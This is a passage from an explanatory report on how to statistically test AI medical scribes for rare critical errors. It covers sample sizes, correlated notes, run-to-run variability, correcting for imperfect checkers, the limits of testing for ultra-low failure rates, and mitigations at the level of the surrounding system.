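Taking logarithms gives n ≈ 3/p for small p, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. Showing a rate below 1 in 1,000 therefore takes about 3,000 notes without a critical error. Conversely, if n notes contain no critical errors, the 95% upper bound on the critical error rate is about 3/n.

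CREOLA's best prompt produced no major omissions in 25 notes, but with so few notes, the exact upper bound on the rate of notes with major omissions is about 11%. A system that left a major omission in one note in nine would have roughly a 5% chance of producing no major omissions in 25 notes.

A test that allows one fault has to be longer. The scribe now passes with either no faulty notes or exactly one, so the equation becomes

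(1 − p)^n + np(1 − p)^(n−1) = 0.05,

and the answer is about 4.74/p, or roughly 4,750 notes for a limit of 1 in 1,000. The longer test is fairer to a good supplier:

| True rate of critical errors | Chance of passing with none in 3,000 | Chance of passing with at most one in 4,750 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 5% | 5% |
| 1 in 2,000 | 22% | 31% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 74% | 92% |

A scribe whose error rate is half the limit will probably fail either test, so a supplier needs a rate far below the limit to be confident of passing. Acceptance sampling is usually more lenient, and ISO's plans accept most batches that are exactly at the limit. That suits a buyer who will receive many batches and can tighten inspection later. When errors can kill, it is more reasonable to make the supplier bear the uncertainty.

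The testers must choose between the two tests before they start. Suppose they plan for 3,000 notes, find one critical error and then decide to continue to 4,750. A scribe with a rate of 1 in 1,000 has two ways to pass, and its chance of passing rises from 5% to about 7.6%. Testers who want to decide as they go can use a chart like the one Musa and Ackerman describe, which sets the boundaries for accepting, rejecting or continuing in advance. In their example, failures after 8 and 16 hours of computing time mean that testing continues, but if the third doesn't come until 62 hours, the buyer can accept the software.

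All these figures assume that reviewers find every critical error. If they find only 80%, 3,000 notes with no critical errors found provide as much evidence as 2,400 perfectly checked ones, so the test needs about 3,750 notes.

If two clinicians spend 15 minutes each on a note, checking 4,750 notes takes 2,375 hours of clinician time, so it makes sense for a health service to test a scribe once on behalf of many practices. A poor scribe takes much less time to test. If the serious errors in the Davis pilot counted as critical, a scribe with the same error rate would produce its second faulty note after about 38 notes on average, and the testers could stop there.

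### Notes by the same doctor

In the Davis pilot, 19 of 356 notes had serious errors, which gives a standard 95% interval of 3.4% to 8.2% for the rate of such notes. That interval assumes the notes are independent, but they came from at most 30 physicians, since one of the 31 volunteers rated none. That is about 12 notes per physician.

Notes by one doctor tend to resemble one another. The doctor has the same accent, microphone and kind of patient, and may always mention allergies in the same hurried phrase. If the scribe mistranscribes that phrase once, it will probably do so again. In the pilot, each physician also graded the errors in their own notes, so a strict grader would have raised the error grades across a dozen notes.

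Statisticians describe this resemblance with a correlation, ρ, which is 0 if two notes by the same doctor are no more alike than any other two. With m notes from each doctor, n notes are worth about

n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

independent ones. The pilot doesn't report ρ. If it were 0.1, the 356 notes would be worth about 170, and the interval would widen to about 2.8% to 9.8%.

The effect is much larger when a few doctors contribute many notes each. With the same ρ, 3,000 notes from 30 doctors are equivalent to about 275 independent notes, and finding no errors would show a rate below 1.1%, not 0.1%. More notes from the same doctors would hardly help, because the equivalent could never exceed 300. For rare errors ρ may be much lower, but a test that finds no errors can't measure it. This is why the specimen takes at most ten notes from each clinician. Even then, a ρ of 0.01 would raise the number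 of notes needed from 4,750 to about 5,200.

### Why one run is not enough

*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) shows how much it matters that general-purpose models' outputs can differ from run to run. The researchers wrote 544 questions that are easy for people, in 136 families of four closely related versions, and asked each of 18 models every question six times.

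On a single try, the five best models answered 96% to 98% of the questions correctly. The researchers then calculated how often a model would get every version in a family right four times, which takes 16 correct answers. The same five models averaged 86%. Asking one question four times, without the other versions, gave 94% to 98%.

The calculation is much stricter than a simple average. If a model answers a question correctly on five of six tries, its average score is 83%. But only 5 of the 15 ways to choose four of those tries leave out the wrong answer, so its score for getting all four right is 33%.

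The best models would have passed only about 60% of the families if their errors had fallen at random. They did better because their errors were concentrated on certain questions. Averaged across all 18 models, about half of the shortfall came from questions a model got wrong on all six tries, and half from questions it sometimes got right. A tester needs many different questions to find the consistent failures and repeated runs to recognise the erratic ones.

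A model can also answer one version of a question correctly and fail a similar one. When one of the 12 best models made any error in a family of four versions, it usually failed only one of them. Likewise, a scribe that records the allergy when a patient says "I'm allergic to penicillin" might miss it in "penicillin brings me out in a rash". The percentages don't apply to scribes, because the researchers chose questions that earlier models had got wrong, and most of the wrong answers involved misreading images.

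Suppose scribe P omits an allergy at random from one draft in a hundred, while scribe Q always omits it for one patient in a hundred, perhaps because of an accent. Running each recording once gives both a failure rate of about 1%. With five runs, P fails at least once on about 5% of the recordings, while Q still fails on 1%. P's failures are spread across all patients, but Q fails the same patients at every visit, so Q's supplier has a specific problem to look for.

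A new recording still improves the estimate of the overall rate more than another run of an old one does. The specimen therefore counts only the first draft from each recording towards the main limits and uses repeated runs only for allergies. If all 1,500 allergy drafts, five from each of 300 recordings, are correct, the cautious upper bound on the omission rate is 3/300, or 1%, rather than 3/1,500, or 0.2%, because drafts from the same recording are not independent. Counting only first drafts also prevents a supplier from running the scribe several times and submitting the best note.

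### Correcting for an imperfect detector

A hospital that can't afford clinicians for every note might use an automatic checker to estimate the error rate. The share of notes it flags is not the share that are flawed, but a simple formula connects them. Let π be the true share of flawed notes, s the share of flawed notes that the checker flags, and f the share of clean notes that it flags by mistake. The share it flags overall is

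q = πs + (1 − π)f.

Subtracting f from both sides gives q − f = π(s − f), so

π = (q − f) / (s − f).

The fact-by-fact checker flagged 24.6% of notes with an omission and 2.7% of clean ones. If it flags 5% of a scribe's notes, the estimated share with an omission is (0.05 − 0.027) / (0.246 − 0.027), or about 10.5%. This is about twice the share flagged, because the omissions the checker misses far outnumber its false alarms.

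This estimate is fragile. The divisor is only 0.219, so an error of one percentage point in the share flagged moves the answer by about 4.6 points. Small changes in the checker's own rates matter nearly as much:

| Assumption | Estimated share of notes with an omission |
|---|---|
| Rates as measured | 10.5% |
| False alarms on 2% of clean notes | 13.3% |
| False alarms on 4% of clean notes | 4.9% |
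| Catches 20% of flawed notes | 13.3% |
| Catches 30% of flawed notes | 8.4% |

If the checker flagged 5% of clean notes, the estimate would be zero. Chance adds further uncertainty. If 50 of 1,000 notes were flagged, the 95% interval would run from about 5% to 17%, even if the checker's own rates were known exactly. Those rates are uncertain and can change from one set of notes to another. The same checker flagged up to 22.4% of clean notes from commercial scribes. With that figure, the formula gives a negative number, so the assumed rates can't be right for these notes.

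Measuring the checker's mistakes on the same notes is safer. Suppose clinicians review all 50 flagged notes and find omissions in 26, then review a random 200 of the 950 unflagged notes and find omissions in 17. That suggests about 81 of the 950 unflagged notes have omissions, for a total of 107 in 1,000, or 10.7%. The clinicians read only 250 notes, and the estimate no longer depends on how the checker performed elsewhere, but the interval is still wide, at roughly 8% to 15%.

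### Rates too low to test

Under the 3/n rule, very strict limits require an impractical amount of testing. Showing that fewer than one note in a million has a critical error would take about 3 million notes with no critical errors, or 1.5 million hours of clinicians' time at the pace assumed above. Similarly, the sampling plans in the Department of Defense standard stop at a limit of 1 defect in 10,000 and are, according to the standard, unsuitable for rates measured in parts per million.

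Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, show that this problem has no purely statistical solution. They consider an observer who starts with no opinion about a program's failure rate and watches it run for a time t₀ without failing. The probability that it survives a further time t is then

t₀ / (t₀ + t).

When t equals t₀, this probability is one half, so a program that has run perfectly for 1,000 hours has only an even chance of running perfectly for another 1,000. Likewise, a scribe that has just produced 3,000 notes without a critical error has an even chance of making at least one in its next 3,000 notes, which is about 100 working days for a doctor who sees 30 patients a day.

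Civil aircraft must have fewer than one catastrophic failure condition in a billion hours. An observer would need to have already watched a billion hours without failure, about 114,000 years, to expect an even chance that the next billion will also be free of failure.

Littlewood and Strigini find that prior evidence about a system, such as the developer's good record or the removal of many faults during testing, helps only modestly. If a development method has succeeded on all of n earlier projects, an observer who began with no opinion of the method should put the chance of another success at (n + 1)/(n + 2), which is 92% after ten projects. Removing faults also brings diminishing returns. In one set of test data, the average time to the next failure rose less than fourfold between the 40th and 130th failures, while the total testing time rose nearly twelvefold.

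A short test can justify great confidence only if the observer was almost as confident beforehand. This is a particular problem for language models, because engineers can't read a model's weights the way they would read a program.

Testing is still useful. Tests of a few thousand notes can show error rates around 1 in 1,000, and current scribes make enough serious errors for much smaller tests to expose them. Testing will get harder as scribes improve, because showing that an error rate is ten times lower takes ten times as many notes.

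### Making do with a rate that tests can show

Littlewood and Strigini's main practical advice is to design the surrounding system so that the software need not be almost perfect. They cite guidance for the British nuclear industry under which a safety case could not assume that critical software fails less than once in 10,000 demands. Any further safety had to come from separate protection.

A hospital can reduce the harm from the scribe's errors by limiting its use, without having to prove anything about the scribe itself. It could exclude consultations about overdoses, where a wrong time in the note can be fatal, or forbid clinicians to prescribe from the note without checking the patient's allergy record. But these rules work only if busy clinicians follow them, and every exclusion makes the scribe less useful.

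Another option is to add a second system as an independent check. Littlewood and Strigini warn against multiplying the two systems' miss rates to estimate how often both will fail, because an input that causes one program to fail is often difficult for another too. Suppose that 5% of recordings are hard to hear, and that the scribe and the second system each miss a fifth of the allergies in those and none in the rest. Each then misses one allergy in 100, and both miss the same allergy once in 500, whereas multiplying their rates would give one in 10,000. The hospital therefore has to measure how often the two fail together. A check that uses different information, such as the patient's existing record or a form completed before the call, is more likely to fail at different times.

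Structured output can help with the most dangerous information. The hospital could require the scribe to record allergies in a separate field instead of in its prose, with four options: an allergy and its details, "patient reports none", "not discussed" and "unclear". A conventional program could block any note that leaves the field empty, compare the entry with the patient's record, and prompt the doctor to confirm it. This follows Littlewood and Strigini's advice to isolate critical functions in simple, separate parts. The separate field also lets the hospital check the entry in every note, as ISO permits for critical defects.

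In the sample note, E1 would then appear as "not discussed", which the doctor could see and correct. The field can still be wrong (one scribe recorded a prawn allergy as "nil known"), so testers have to count errors in it as strictly as errors in the prose.

Monitoring after release provides evidence that no test can, because it covers the patients and clinics that use the scribe. But this evidence accumulates slowly. At 100 audited notes a month, a year without a critical error would show only that the rate is below about 1 in 400. The audits are better at detecting a sharp rise in the error rate. The chance of finding critical errors in two or more of 300 audited notes is about 4% if the true rate is 1 in 1,000, and about 80% if it has risen to 1 in 100.

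The older standards have rules for this too. Under the Department of Defense scheme, inspectors tighten their criteria when two batches fail within five consecutive batches. If five batches then fail under the tighter criteria, they stop accepting batches until the supplier has corrected the problem. They apply these rules to each class of defect separately, so a good record on minor defects can't delay the response to critical ones.

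When the scribe changes, the earlier results may no longer apply. Littlewood and Strigini point out that a repair can introduce a new fault, and that there is no upper limit on how much worse it could make the software. When a supplier replaces the underlying model, it changes far more than one line of code. The hospital can run the old and new versions on the same recordings to spot obvious differences within days, but a few hundred matching results can't show that the new version still meets a limit of 1 in 1,000.
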